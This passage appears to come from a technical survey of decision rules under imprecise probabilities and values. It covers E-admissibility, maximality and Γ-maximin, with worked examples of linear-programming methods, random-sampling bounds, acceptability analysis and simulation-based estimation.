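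The tests had 4 or 64 states and 16, 64 or 256 options, with varying shares of maximal options. The sorting method was the fastest in every scenario. Removing options by interval dominance first, as Troffaes had suggested, made it no faster, but helped a competing method that solves a single larger program for each option. With 64 states, 256 options and a credal set defined by 64 bounds, that larger program has 16,384 variables, while the program for comparing two options has 64. The effort of generating menus with known numbers of maximal options limited the size of the tests, so an agent may be able to handle larger problems.

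*Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and interval dominance* (2021) extends this work to other rules, including Γ-maximax, which picks the option with the highest best-case value. The paper does not cover credal sets with non-linear constraints, which can arise when the agent regards events as independent.

For E-admissibility, the most relevant timings come from Toffano and Wilson, who let the weights range over a polytope. They look for options that are strictly better than all others at some weights. This excludes options that are only ever tied for best, such as C at c = 0.5. In their setting, dropping these options never lowers the best available value if no two options are equivalent. Their method solves n linear programs, each with about n + q constraints, where q is the number of limits on the weights.

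| Objectives | Linear programs | Epigraph corners | Options left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08 s | 0.05 s | 4 |
| 5 | 0.65 s | 0.64 s | 15 |
| 8 | 2.7 s | 43 s | 40 |

The comparison may favour linear programs because they ran on a mature commercial solver. But the number of epigraph corners grows so quickly with the number of objectives that better software would probably only delay the problem. The last column shows that an exact answer may still leave many options. With eight objectives, 40 of the 100 options were each the single best choice at some plausible weights. Learning more about the weights rules out more options. With five objectives, increasing the number of constraints on the weights from 0 to 15 reduced the average number of options left from 23 to 5.

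### Mixing the sampled models

An agent that has already sampled some models can often get more out of them by solving a linear program. Let the sample be m₁ to m_N, and suppose that M is convex, in the sense that every mixture of its value vectors is also the value vector of some plausible model. For each option d, the agent looks for shares λ₁ to λ_N that are never negative, add up to 1 and satisfy

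Σ λⱼ(Eⱼ(d) − Eⱼ(e)) ≥ 0 for every rival e

where Eⱼ is the expected utility under mⱼ. If such shares exist, d is best under a mixture of the sampled models. Write co(S) for the set of all mixtures of models in the sample S. Every sampled model belongs to co(S), and co(S) lies inside M because M is convex. Adding models never removes an E-admissible option, so

opt(S) ⊆ opt(co(S)) ⊆ opt(M)

The agent can therefore only gain by doing this, and it doesn't have to evaluate any more models.

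Suppose the sample contains only the weights 0.3 and 0.7, and let c = 0.55. C isn't best at either weight, but when the two models have equal shares, A and B are both worth 0.5 and C is worth 0.55, so the program recovers C. Any share between 37.5% and 62.5% for the model at 0.3 also works. At c = 0.45, the program correctly rejects C, because no mixture makes it best. Here the sample contains all the extreme points of M, so co(S) equals M and the answer is exact on every menu.

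Mixing doesn't help with models outside the sample's range. If the agent samples 0.6 and 0.7, every mixture lies between them, so the agent still misses B at c = 0.45.

The error bound for a δ-cover also improves, because δ now only has to limit the distance from each plausible model to the nearest mixture. Suppose the agent samples the weights 0.35 and 0.65. The weight 0.5 is 0.15 from the nearest sampled weight, so without mixing, the agent needs a tolerance of 0.3. The mixtures include every weight from 0.35 to 0.65, so every plausible weight is within 0.05 of a mixture, and a tolerance of 0.1 is enough.

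If M isn't convex, mixing can admit options that are not E-admissible. For the agent with two advisers, who accepts only the weights 0.3 and 0.7, C is not E-admissible at c = 0.55, but the linear program would accept it at w = 0.5, a weight neither adviser finds plausible. Mixing still gives correct answers for maximality when M isn't convex.

### Where exact methods stop

Some non-convex sets are manageable because they consist of a few convex pieces. Decadt and colleagues start from a finite list of options that a decision maker has rejected. If she rejected an option when two others remained, at least one of them must have been better, but we may not know which. Each possibility gives a different convex piece of the credal set. Their three-state example has two pieces. The agent solves a feasibility problem for each, finds that neither contains a witness for the third option, and so can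 reject it.

Strict inequalities define each piece, but linear programs can't include them directly. Decadt and colleagues therefore drop the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. They can then scale any positive difference up to at least 1, so they replace each strict inequality with the ordinary linear constraint that the difference is at least 1.

The number of pieces can grow quickly because the agent has to consider every combination of explanations for the rejections. Ten rejections with three possible explanations each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and the agent may have to solve a problem for each one before it can reject an option.

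A harder case is an agent whose beliefs and values both vary. Let xᵢ(d, s) be the score of option d on objective i in state s. The lead of d over e is then

Σ p(s) · wᵢ · (xᵢ(d, s) − xᵢ(e, s)), summed over all states and objectives

This is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the probabilities when the weights are fixed and linear in the weights when the probabilities are fixed. Suppose the probabilities and the weights each form a polytope and the agent accepts every combination of the two. Extreme points are then still enough for maximality:

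1. Take any plausible pair (p, w) and hold w fixed. The lead is linear in p, so it is at least as high at some corner of the first polytope.
2. Hold p at that corner. The lead is now linear in w, so it is at least as high at some corner of the second polytope.

So if d does at least as well as e under some plausible pair, it also does so under some pair of corners. If one polytope has six corners and the other has ten, the agent only has to check 60 pairs.

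E-admissibility is harder to check, because one pair (p, w) has to satisfy the inequalities for all the rivals at once, and this pair may not consist of corners. The inequalities multiply p by w, and both are unknown, so the problem is not a linear program. If only one or two probabilities are uncertain, the agent can try several values for them and solve a linear program for the weights each time. This misses an E-admissible action only if the action is optimal solely at probabilities between the ones tried.

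Some bilinear problems are easy to solve. In the invasive species example, the chance of successful eradication multiplies the weights. Suppose each option has its own chance of success that can vary independently of the others. A higher chance never lowers an option's value, so the agent can test an option by giving it its highest chance of success and each rival its lowest. Only the weights are then unknown, so a linear program gives the exact answer.

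Sequences of decisions cause similar problems. Calculating a plan's expected utility involves multiplying the probabilities of successive events, which can lead to non-linear programs. Kikuti and colleagues show that these become linear if the constraints at each chance event don't depend on the probabilities of other events. But there may still be too many plans to compare. If a chance event leads to one of three later decisions, and there are two ways to continue from each, the agent has 2³ = 8 plans to compare. With twenty later decisions it would have over a million, and the program for each plan would need an inequality for every other plan.

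Rounding can also make an exact method give the wrong answer, especially when options are nearly tied. Toffano and Wilson found that rounding could make their programs fail, and avoided this by converting the numbers to fractions. This made the methods based on linear programs up to 5 times slower and those based on extreme points up to 15 times slower.

Finally, the agent may be unable to write its models as formulas. If a model is a large simulation, the agent can run it and record the value of each option, but it has no inequalities to give to a solver. If the agent knows that M is convex, it can still mix the models it has run, because mixing requires only their value vectors. But a linear program can't find a witness outside those mixtures, so the agent has to choose and run more models to look for one.

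## How many randomly drawn models are enough

Troffaes called the question of how large a random sample has to be "definitely worth further investigation". Elementary probability is enough to answer much of it, provided the agent first chooses a probability distribution to draw its models from. For now, suppose the draws are independent and the agent calculates every expected utility exactly.

### The chance of missing an option

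An option's acceptability is the probability p that a randomly drawn model makes it best. Each draw misses the option with probability 1 − p, so n draws all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an option's acceptability is p, meaning that a randomly drawn model makes it optimal with probability p, then n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. This is at most e^(−pn), so ln(1/η)/p draws are enough to keep the chance of missing the option below η. For η = 5%, that is about 3/p draws: 30 for an acceptability of 10%, 300 for 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%. The number of states, objectives and rival options affects this result only through p.

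The agent doesn't know p in advance, because it doesn't yet know which options are admissible. It can instead choose a threshold p and try to find every option whose acceptability is at least that high. If ties have probability zero, the acceptabilities add up to 1, so at most 1/p options reach the threshold. The chance of missing at least one of them is no more than the sum of the chances of missing each, which is at most (1/p)e^(−pn). It is therefore enough to take

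n ≥ (1/p) ln(1/(pη))

For p = 0.01 and η = 0.05, this gives 761 draws, whether the menu has a hundred options or a million. On a menu of three options, at most three can reach the threshold, so 410 draws are enough. The agent should count two options as one if they are worth the same under every model.

The formula does not help when every model has a different best option, as in the earlier examples of infinite menus. In that case, if the agent draws its models from a continuous distribution, every option has acceptability zero, and the agent needs a tolerance to recover the options it misses.

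### Disagreements about pairs

Under maximality, the agent's mistakes come from false unanimity. Let q be the probability that a drawn model makes d worth at least as much as e. If q is at least p, the chance that e beats d under every sampled model is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. A menu of N options has N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so it is enough to take

n ≥ (1/p) ln(N(N − 1)/η)

With 50 options there are 2,450 ordered pairs, and p = 0.01 and η = 0.05 give 1,080 draws. With 95% probability, whenever a randomly drawn model has at least a 1% chance of ranking d at least as high as e, some model in the sample ranks them that way. The number of draws grows slowly with the number of options, reaching 1,543 for 500 options.

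We can lower these figures slightly. Without ties, the chances of false unanimity in the two directions add up to (1 − q)ⁿ + qⁿ. If both directions reach the threshold, this is at most (1 − p)ⁿ + pⁿ, and pⁿ is negligible. The agent can therefore count each pair once, which reduces the number of draws from 1,080 to 1,011.

A small sample can be enough to keep an option under maximality even if the option's acceptability is zero. In the two-objective example with c = 0.45, suppose the agent draws w uniformly from 0.3 to 0.7. C is never best, but it has a 37.5% chance of doing at least as well as A on each draw, and the same chance of doing at least as well as B. Eight draws are enough for a 95% chance that C is maximal on the sample.

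### What a missed option costs

Now let c = 0.505. C is best when w is between 0.495 and 0.505, a fortieth of the range, so its acceptability is 0.025. The agent needs 119 draws for a 95% chance of finding C. But if the agent misses C, it loses at most 0.005, because at every weight either A or B is worth at least 0.5.

| c | C's acceptability | Draws for a 95% chance of finding C | Largest loss without C |
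|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.25 | 11 | 0.05 |
| 0.505 | 0.025 | 119 | 0.005 |
| 0.501 | 0.005 | 598 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0 | No number is enough | 0 |

At c = 0.5, C is best only at w = 0.5, which has probability zero, so random sampling will never find C. C is still E-admissible, but the agent loses nothing by leaving it out, since A and B are just as good at that weight.

Missing a hard-to-find option loses little utility here. Suppose that under some model m, an option is worth L more than any rival. It is still best under any model whose values differ from m's by at most L/2, so its acceptability is at least the probability of drawing such a model. When a single weight is uncertain, this probability is considerable unless L is small.

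With many objectives, the probability of drawing a model that favors a given action can be tiny even when L is large. Suppose there are ten objectives, and the agent finds every weight vector plausible and samples them uniformly. The menu contains ten specialists, each of which scores 1 on its own objective and 0 on the others, and a safe option that scores 0.5 on everything. A specialist is best when its objective has at least half of the total weight, which happens with probability (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512. A hundred draws miss any given specialist with probability 82%, yet leaving that specialist out lowers the agent's utility by 0.5 if all the weight is on its objective. With twenty objectives, the probability that a draw favors a given specialist falls to 1 in 524,288, and the agent would need about 1.6 million draws for a 95% chance of finding it. Testing the extreme points, each of which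 puts all the weight on one objective, finds every specialist with only one test per objective.

With ten objectives, leaving out one specialist lowers the value of the best available option by only about 0.0001, averaged over the sampling distribution. An agent that believes this distribution can reasonably ignore specialists, but it could also have averaged its utility functions into one from the start. An agent without a distribution it believes in has more reason to worry about the largest loss.

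Near-duplicates can also make an option's acceptability a poor guide to the utility lost by leaving it out. At c = 0.505, A has an acceptability of 0.4875. Adding an option that scores 0.99 on the first objective and 0.02 on the second lowers this to 0.083, because the new option is better than A when w is below 2/3. Leaving A out then reduces utility by at most 0.001, because the new option is nearly as good wherever A is best.

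### Random covers

The agent can limit the loss from every omission to 2δ by drawing enough models that the sample is a δ-cover, meaning that every plausible model is within δ of a sampled one.

Suppose we can divide M into K regions such that the value vectors in each region differ by at most δ, and the agent draws from each region with probability at least q. If every region contains a draw, the sample is a δ-cover. By the same argument as before, this happens with probability at least 1 − η if

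n ≥ (1/q) ln(K/η)

In the two-objective example, four intervals of width 0.1 cover the plausible weights, so 18 draws are enough for δ = 0.1 with 95% probability. Two deliberately chosen weights, 0.4 and 0.6, are also enough for δ = 0.1.

Random covers need many more models as the number of uncertain quantities grows. Suppose k independent numbers describe a model, each uniform over its own range, and two models are close enough if no number differs by more than a quarter of its range. A deliberately chosen grid needs two values of each number, so 2^k models. For random draws, we can cut each range into quarters, which gives 4^k equally likely regions.

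| Uncertain numbers | Models in a deliberate grid | Random draws that are enough, with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 18 |
| 2 | 4 | 93 |
| 5 | 32 | 10,166 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 17.7 million |

The last figure is an upper bound, but not a very loose one. A draw is close enough to a particular corner only if all ten numbers fall in the right quarter of their ranges, so covering just that one corner with 95% probability takes 3.1 million draws. The earlier figure of 761 draws doesn't depend on k because it only covers options with an acceptability of at least 1%. An option that is best only near a corner may have a much lower acceptability.

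### Checks after sampling

The agent can also check its sample after drawing it. Define the unseen mass as the probability that the next draw makes an option best that no earlier draw did. On a menu of N options without ties, the expected unseen mass after n draws is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ ≤ N/(e·n)

where pᵢ is the acceptability of option i and e ≈ 2.718. The inequality holds because p(1 − p)ⁿ is never more than 1/(e·n). With 50 options and 1,000 draws, the expected unseen mass is therefore at most 1.8%, whatever the acceptabilities are.

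The Good-Turing estimate of the unseen mass also uses the results of the draws. The agent counts the options that were best exactly once and divides by n. If six options won exactly once in 500 draws, the estimate is 1.2%. Option i wins exactly once with probability n·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing over the options and dividing by n gives the estimate's expected value, Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the expected unseen mass after n − 1 draws.

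The estimate can be badly wrong on a short menu. At c = 0.505, a hundred draws miss C with probability 8%. When they do, A and B have almost certainly each won many times, so no option has won exactly once and the estimate is zero, although the unseen mass is 2.5%.

A fresh test sample gives a proper bound on the unseen mass. The agent fixes its list of options, draws 300 new models and checks whether any of them makes an unlisted option best. If the unseen mass were 1%, the probability that none of them did would be 0.99³⁰⁰, which is just under 5%. So if none does, the agent can be 95% confident that the unseen mass is at most about 1%. If exactly one does, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

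The test needs fresh draws. An agent that keeps searching until 300 draws in a row produce no new winner has given itself many chances to pass. If it wants to add new winners to its list and test again, it can divide the 5% among the tests, allowing 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on. The first test then needs 369 draws and the second 439.

Recording the loss in each test is more useful. The loss for a new model is the value of the best option on the menu minus the value of the best option on the agent's list. If no loss in 300 draws exceeds 0.02, the agent can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the models give a larger loss. Omitting a near-duplicate like A would then do no harm. However, the test would probably not reveal a missing specialist, since with ten objectives there is a 56% chance that none of the 300 draws favours it.

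### Acceptability analysis

Acceptability comes from decision support, where analysts have long used random weights to compare options. *SMAA* (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998) introduced stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis for groups that can't or won't state their preferences. The analyst asks which valuations would make each option preferred and what share of the weight space they fill.

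Later versions also calculate the probability that an option comes second, third and so on. Tervonen and Lahdelma (2007) say in *Implementing stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis* that these probabilities describe the variety of preferences that lead to each rank. Tervonen and two colleagues compared ten possible groups of elevators for a high-rise building, narrowed them down to four, and found one of these to be clearly the best compromise.

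Tervonen (2007), in *New directions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, gives the number of draws needed to estimate an acceptability to within ±A with 95% confidence:

K = 1.96²/(4A²)

When K models are drawn at random, the estimate of a true share p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/K), which is at most 1/(2√K). About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean, so (1.96/(2A))² draws are enough to estimate a share to within A with about 95% confidence. For A = 0.01, that is 9,604 draws, regardless of the number of objectives.

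Estimating acceptabilities to within ±0.01 is not enough for an agent that wants the full choice set. At that precision, an acceptability of 0.001 is indistinguishable from zero, but an option with that acceptability is E-admissible. With twenty objectives, 9,604 draws have a 98% chance of missing any given specialist. The resulting estimate of zero is extremely accurate, but leaving out the specialist can reduce the agent's utility by 0.5.

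Tervonen suggests calling an option inefficient if its acceptability is near zero, for example below 0.05. This rule would discard C at c = 0.505, which is harmless, but it would also discard all the specialists. It is a reasonable way to shorten a list when people will review the results and reconsider, as Tervonen intends, but it is less suitable for approximating E-admissibility.

The analysis also gives each option a central weight vector, the average of the weights that make it best. When the table of scores is fixed, any average of such weights also makes the option best, because the conditions for being best are linear in the weights. So the agent can show people a typical set of priorities that supports the option, such as w = 0.5 for C. Estimating this average accurately takes more draws when the option is rarely best. Tervonen's formula gives 384,160 draws for an accuracy of ±0.01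 at an acceptability of 0.025.

Drawing the weights can be slow too. To draw k weights uniformly, Tervonen generates k − 1 random numbers between 0 and 1, sorts them together with 0 and 1, and takes the gaps between neighbours. If the weights have upper limits, he discards the draws that exceed them. With twenty objectives and a limit of 0.1 on each weight, his formula for the rejection rate implies that only about one draw in 270 is kept. Analysts sometimes use a random walk through the plausible weights instead, but its successive draws aren't independent, so the sample sizes above no longer apply exactly.

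### Extent without a distribution

Jansen and colleagues measure how much of a credal set supports an E-admissible option without using a sampling distribution. In terms of a committee of experts, they ask how far the members can disagree while all regarding the same option as best. They propose two measures:

- The maximal extent is the greatest distance between two distributions that both make the option best. With distance measured by the largest change in any one state's probability, the agent can calculate it by solving one linear program per state.
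- The uniform extent measures the room around a single distribution. Raise or lower the probability of one state by ε and spread the opposite change evenly over the others. The uniform extent is the largest ε for which some distribution allows every such shift while staying in the credal set and keeping the option best. One linear program finds it.

In an example from Jansen and colleagues, the probability of the first state lies between 0.3 and 0.8. An option that pays 1 in the first state is best when this probability is from 0.5 to 0.8, so its maximal extent is 0.3 and its uniform extent is 0.15. An option that pays 1 in the second state is best from 0.3 to 0.5, so its maximal extent is 0.2 and its uniform extent is 0.1. Jansen and colleagues see this as an argument for choosing the first option.

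They recommend using both measures, because a long, thin region has a large maximal extent even if its volume is small. If we apply the measures to weights, C has a maximal extent of 0.01 at c = 0.505 and zero at c = 0.5.

The specialists score much higher on these measures than on acceptability. With ten objectives, a specialist has a maximal extent of 0.5 and a uniform extent of 0.05, each half the value for the set of all weight vectors, but its acceptability is only 1 in 512. Volume shrinks exponentially with the number of objectives, while these distances don't. But an agent needs linear constraints to calculate these extents, and with such constraints it can also find the exact choice set by linear programming.

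### Scenario bounds for Γ-maximin

Acceptability doesn't help much with Γ-maximin, which depends on each option's worst value. The relevant results come from the scenario approach in engineering, where designers need solutions that satisfy infinitely many constraints. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, studied the effect of imposing only a random sample of the constraints. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, later made the results exact for problems they call fully supported.

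To put Γ-maximin in this form, let the agent choose a mixture of options and a number t. It makes t as large as possible, subject to the constraint that the mixture is worth at least t under every model. In the scenario version, it imposes this constraint only for N randomly drawn models. Let d be the number of decision variables. As *On the computational complexity and generalization properties of multi-stage and recursive scenario programs* (2014) explains, it is enough for N to satisfy

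Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed over i from 0 to d − 1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i draws from N. With probability at least 1 − β, the chance that a new model breaks the constraint is then no more than ε. If d = 1, the condition is just (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, the formula for missing an option.

A mixture of three options has two free probabilities, and t is a third variable, so d = 3. For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the agent needs 628 draws. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) uses a simpler formula, N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d). This number of draws is always sufficient, but here it is 1,200, and for a mixture of 50 options it is 10,600.

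These results require a convex set of choices, and a menu without mixtures isn't convex. In the non-convex problems studied in *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026), the designer can't calculate a sufficient sample size in advance, partly because a sampled constraint can affect the solution even if the solution doesn't lie on its boundary. The designer has to assess the risk after sampling. The software toolbox in *Scen-Opt* (2026) does this for convex problems, using the number of draws, the confidence level and the number of sampled constraints needed to reconstruct the solution.

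A finite menu avoids the difficulty. For any one option, the chance that a new model values it below its lowest sampled value exceeds ε only if every draw missed the fraction ε of models that value it least, which has probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. Adding this bound up over all the options covers whichever one the agent picks. With 50 options, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05, 691 draws are enough, far fewer than the short formula requires for a mixture of the options.

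All these bounds limit how often the agent gets less than t, but not how much less. Suppose an option scores 0.6 on nine objectives and 0 on the tenth. Its true worst value is 0, when all the weight is on the tenth objective. But if the agent draws 300 weight vectors uniformly, the option's worst sampled value has a median of 0.31. An agent using Γ-maximin on the sample will therefore often prefer this option to one worth 0.3 whatever the weights.

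### Where the sampling distribution comes from

*Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) describes the scenario approach as distribution-free because the designer doesn't need a mathematical model of the distribution. For example, an engineer can use past wind measurements as samples, and the bound then applies to future wind. An agent that merely finds many utility functions plausible has no comparable source of samples. It has to choose the distribution itself, and every probability in this section depends on that choice.

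Uniform sampling doesn't settle the matter, because it depends on how the agent describes its models. The weights from 0.3 to 0.7 are those for which a full swing on the first objective is worth between 3/7 and 7/3 times as much as one on the second. The agent could draw this ratio uniformly instead of the weight. At c = 0.505, the results are:

| The agent draws uniformly | A is best | B is best | C is best |
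|---|---|---|---|
| The weight w | 48.75% | 48.75% | 2.5% |
| The ratio of the first swing to the second | 69% | 29% | 2.1% |

If the agent inverted the ratio, A and B would swap places. The model set and the true choice set are the same in all three cases. Tervonen notes a similar problem with scaling. If the analyst scales each objective by the best and worst scores on the menu, adding an option can change the scale and therefore the acceptabilities of the other options.

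Simple ways of drawing whole utility functions can be even more misleading. Dias and Vetschera, in *On generating utility functions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, examine a method that draws random numbers, sorts them and assigns them, in order, to the performance levels on the menu. In one of their examples, a performance of 50 out of 100 is the tenth of twelve levels, counting from the worst, so its average utility is 9/11, or 0.82. On another criterion, 50 is the third of twelve levels and its average utility is 0.18, a difference due entirely to the other options on the menu.

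Adding evenly spaced levels removes this bias, but then almost every function the agent draws is nearly a straight line. With 51 levels, the middle level's utility has a standard deviation of only 0.07, so the agent hardly ever draws a function that gives it a utility of 0.8. Dias and Vetschera propose drawing the utility of the middle level first, then the utilities of the levels halfway between it and each end, and so on. Functions drawn this way vary much more.

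Another approach is to infer a distribution from what people say. Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2023), in *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, question the usual practice of giving sampled models equal probability. They use a person's comparisons of options to find a reference value function, and give other functions less probability the further they are from it. This makes acceptability more meaningful as a measure of support. But reweighting a sample doesn't change which options are best under some model in it, so the sampled choice set stays the same. If the agent draws its models from such a distribution, it is also more likely to miss options that are best only under unusual values.

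An agent that only wants to find admissible options can use the distribution as a search tool, so the distribution doesn't have to represent anyone's beliefs. The agent can also bound how much the choice of distribution matters. If another distribution never gives a set of models more than r times the probability that the sampling distribution gives it, an unseen mass of 1% under the sampling distribution is at most r% under the other. In the two-objective example, r is 7/3 if the agent draws the weight and someone else would have drawn the ratio, so an unseen mass of 1% under the agent's distribution is at most about 2.3% under the other person's.

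The agent can also divide its draws equally between several distributions. With two distributions, each option is at least half as likely to turn up in a draw as under either one alone, so the agent needs at most about twice as many draws. With ten objectives, for example, it could draw half of its models uniformly and half from the ten extreme points. Each specialist is then best with a probability of at least 1/20 per draw, and the agent has a 95% chance of finding all eleven options in 108 draws. With uniform draws alone, it would need about 2,700.

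## When expected utilities are themselves estimated

When an agent values its options by simulation, it samples twice. It first chooses which models to examine, then simulates some outcomes for each model and option and averages their utilities. So far we have treated these averages as exact, but with finitely many simulated outcomes they are only estimates. Their errors have different effects from the errors caused by leaving out models.

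### Noise can admit forbidden options

With exact expected utilities, an agent that samples from M never accepts an option that E-admissibility forbids, but with noisy estimates it can. In the two-objective example with c = 0.45, C is forbidden because A or B is worth at least 0.5 at every weight. Suppose the agent knows what A and B are worth, but C is a gamble that scores 1 on both objectives with probability 0.45 and 0 on both otherwise. If the agent tests a weight very close to 0.5 and estimates C's value from 100 simulated outcomes, there is a 13% chance that C scores 1 in more than half of them and the agent permits it.

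Testing more models makes this worse. If the agent tests 20 weights within 0.005 of 0.5 and simulates 100 new outcomes for each, there is a 94% chance that C looks best at least once. Noise can also hide a permissible option, because an option that leads by only 0.01 will often look worse than a rival.

### A bound for both kinds of error

Suppose S is a δ-cover drawn from M and every estimate is within τ of the true value. Write Ê for the estimated values and Ŝ for the sample with these values in place of the true ones. If d is best under a plausible model, then its true shortfall under some neighbour s in the sample is at most 2δ, as before. For every rival e,

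Êₛ(e) ≤ Eₛ(e) + τ ≤ Eₛ(d) + 2δ + τ ≤ Êₛ(d) + 2δ + 2τ

So the agent keeps d if it allows an estimated shortfall of 2δ + 2τ. Conversely, if an option's estimated shortfall under s is at most 2δ + 2τ, its true shortfall is at most 2τ more than that. Since s belongs to M,

opt(M) ⊆ opt^{2δ+2τ}(Ŝ) ⊆ opt^{2δ+4τ}(M)

With δ = 0.1 and τ = 0.02, the agent allows an estimated shortfall of up to 0.24, and every option it keeps is truly within 0.28 of the best under some plausible model.

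The agent can still be certain about some options. If an option's estimated lead over every rival is at least 2τ under some sampled model, it is best under that model and therefore E-admissible. If its estimated shortfall is more than 2δ + 2τ under every sampled model, it is forbidden. All other options remain undecided.

A medical example shows why the size of a difference in estimated expected utility matters. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) uses simulations under 12 probability distributions to compare standard care with a treatment that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. The treatment is clearly better if its effect is estimated from the trial alone, and standard care is clearly better under a more conservative estimate, so both are E-admissible. Standard care is also better under another distribution, but by so little that Iskandar doesn't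 rely on that result for the conclusion.

### How many outcomes to simulate

Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of outcomes. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the average of n independent outcomes misses the true value by more than τ with probability at most 2e^(−2nτ²). With K pairs of a model and an option, the chance that any estimate misses by more than τ is at most K times this, so it is enough to take

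n ≥ ln(2K/η) / (2τ²)

where η is the acceptable chance of failure. For 761 models and 50 options, K is 38,050. With τ = 0.02 and η = 0.05, the agent needs about 17,800 outcomes per pair, or 677 million in total.

Halving τ to make the estimates more accurate quadruples n, the number of outcomes per pair. Doubling the number of models raises n by only about 870, but the total number of outcomes still roughly doubles because there are twice as many pairs.

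The sample of 761 models was sized to find options with an acceptability of at least 1%, and it need not form a cover. The agent can still keep options with an estimated shortfall of up to 2τ = 0.04. Each of the two samples fails with probability at most 5%, so with probability at least 90% the agent both finds every option with an acceptability of 1% or more and keeps only options within 4τ = 0.08 of the best under some plausible model.

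### One set of outcomes for many utility functions

If the models share one probability distribution and differ only in their utility functions, the agent can simulate one set of outcomes for each option, record them in full, and apply every utility function to the same record. Hoeffding's inequality still applies to each pair, and adding up the chances of failure doesn't require the errors to be independent. The agent therefore needs 17,800 outcomes for each of the 50 options, about 890,000 in total instead of 677 million. If the options don't affect which state occurs, the same 17,800 simulated states can serve all 50 options.

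Sharing outcomes also stops extra models from adding more chances of a mistake. In the example with 20 weights, C's estimated value is then the same at every weight, so the chance of wrongly permitting it stays at about 13%. Simulating different options on the same states helps too, because the agent only needs the differences between their values. If two all-or-nothing gambles, each worth about 0.5, differ in only 1% of states, using the same states for both takes at most a fiftieth as many outcomes as drawing states independently for each, with the same precision.

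When utility is a weighted sum of scores on k objectives, the agent doesn't need to sample weights. If it estimates every option's expected score on every objective to within τ, every weighted average of those estimates is also within τ of its true value. With 50 options and ten objectives, the agent has 500 expected scores to estimate, and about 12,400 outcomes per option are enough for τ = 0.02 and η = 0.05. It can then run the earlier linear programs on the estimated scores, accepting any option that falls short of the best by at most 0.04 at some plausible weights. This covers all plausible weights, so δ is zero.

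Outcomes simulated under a few probability distributions can likewise be reused for any mixture of them, because an option's value under a mixture is a weighted average of its values under the components. Iskandar uses this to calculate the value of perfect information, the average gain from learning the uncertain quantities before choosing. This value is at most £349 per patient under any one of the 12 distributions, but reaches £514 under a mixture of two of them.

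### Importance sampling for several probability distributions

Outcomes simulated under one distribution can also serve a different one if the agent reweights them. This method is called importance sampling. The agent draws outcomes x₁ to xₙ from a distribution q, and estimates the expected utility under another distribution p by

(1/n) Σ u(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Outcomes that are more likely under p than under q get more weight. The average is correct in expectation as long as q gives positive probability to every outcome that p does.

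For example, suppose the agent tosses a simulated fair coin 100 times and gets 50 heads. To estimate values for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, it gives each head a weight of 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 and each tail a weight of 0.6. Unequal weights make the estimate noisier. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², where wᵢ is the weight of outcome i. Here it is 86, so the estimate is about as precise as one from 86 tosses of the 70% coin. If each outcome is instead a sequence of ten tosses, the weights of the tosses multiply, and the effective size of a large sample is only about 23% of its actual size.

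The earlier sample sizes also have to increase. If no weight is larger than r, a weighted utility can be anywhere from 0 to r, so Hoeffding's inequality requires r² times as many outcomes. That is about twice as many for one toss, but over 800 times as many for ten. Importance sampling therefore works best for distributions close to q.

### Two biases in an estimated worst case

Under Γ-maximin, examining too few models makes an option's worst value look too good, as before. Noise in the estimates has the opposite effect, because the minimum tends to come from a model whose simulation underestimated the option's value.

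Suppose an option is worth 0.5 under every model, and the agent estimates each value from 100 separate outcomes worth either 0 or 1, so each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest estimate is then 0.42 on average with 10 models and 0.37 with 100. With 100 models, the lowest estimate has an 83% chance of being below 0.4, in which case an agent using Γ-maximin prefers a rival option that is certain to be worth 0.4. The two biases can cancel, but the agent has no reason to expect them to.

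Decadt, de Cooman and De Bock (2019), in *Monte Carlo Estimation for Imprecise Probabilities*, use a similar case to argue against simulating each distribution separately. They study estimators that share one set of random draws across all the distributions, for example through importance sampling or by reusing the random numbers behind the simulation. With the second method, if the random number is 0.6, a coin with a 70% chance of heads lands heads and a fair coin lands tails.

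For these estimators, they prove that the estimated worst value is never too high on average, and that its average error doesn't grow with the number of draws. The proof requires the expected minimum over the distributions for a single draw to be greater than minus infinity, which always holds when utilities lie between 0 and 1. If the agent minimises over only a few of the distributions in the set, rather than all of them, its estimate can still be too high.

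An error that doesn't grow may still not shrink to zero. An estimator is strongly consistent if it converges to the true value with probability 1 as the number of draws increases. Decadt and colleagues prove strong consistency for any finite set of distributions. They also prove it for infinite sets described by finitely many bounded parameters, if the change in each draw's reweighted utility is at most some factor times the change in the parameters. This factor may depend on the draw, but its expected value must be finite. They use such conditions to prove that importance sampling gives a consistent estimate of the highest probability that a beam resting on a spring will fail, when the mean and standard deviation of a normally distributed quantity are known only to lie within intervals.

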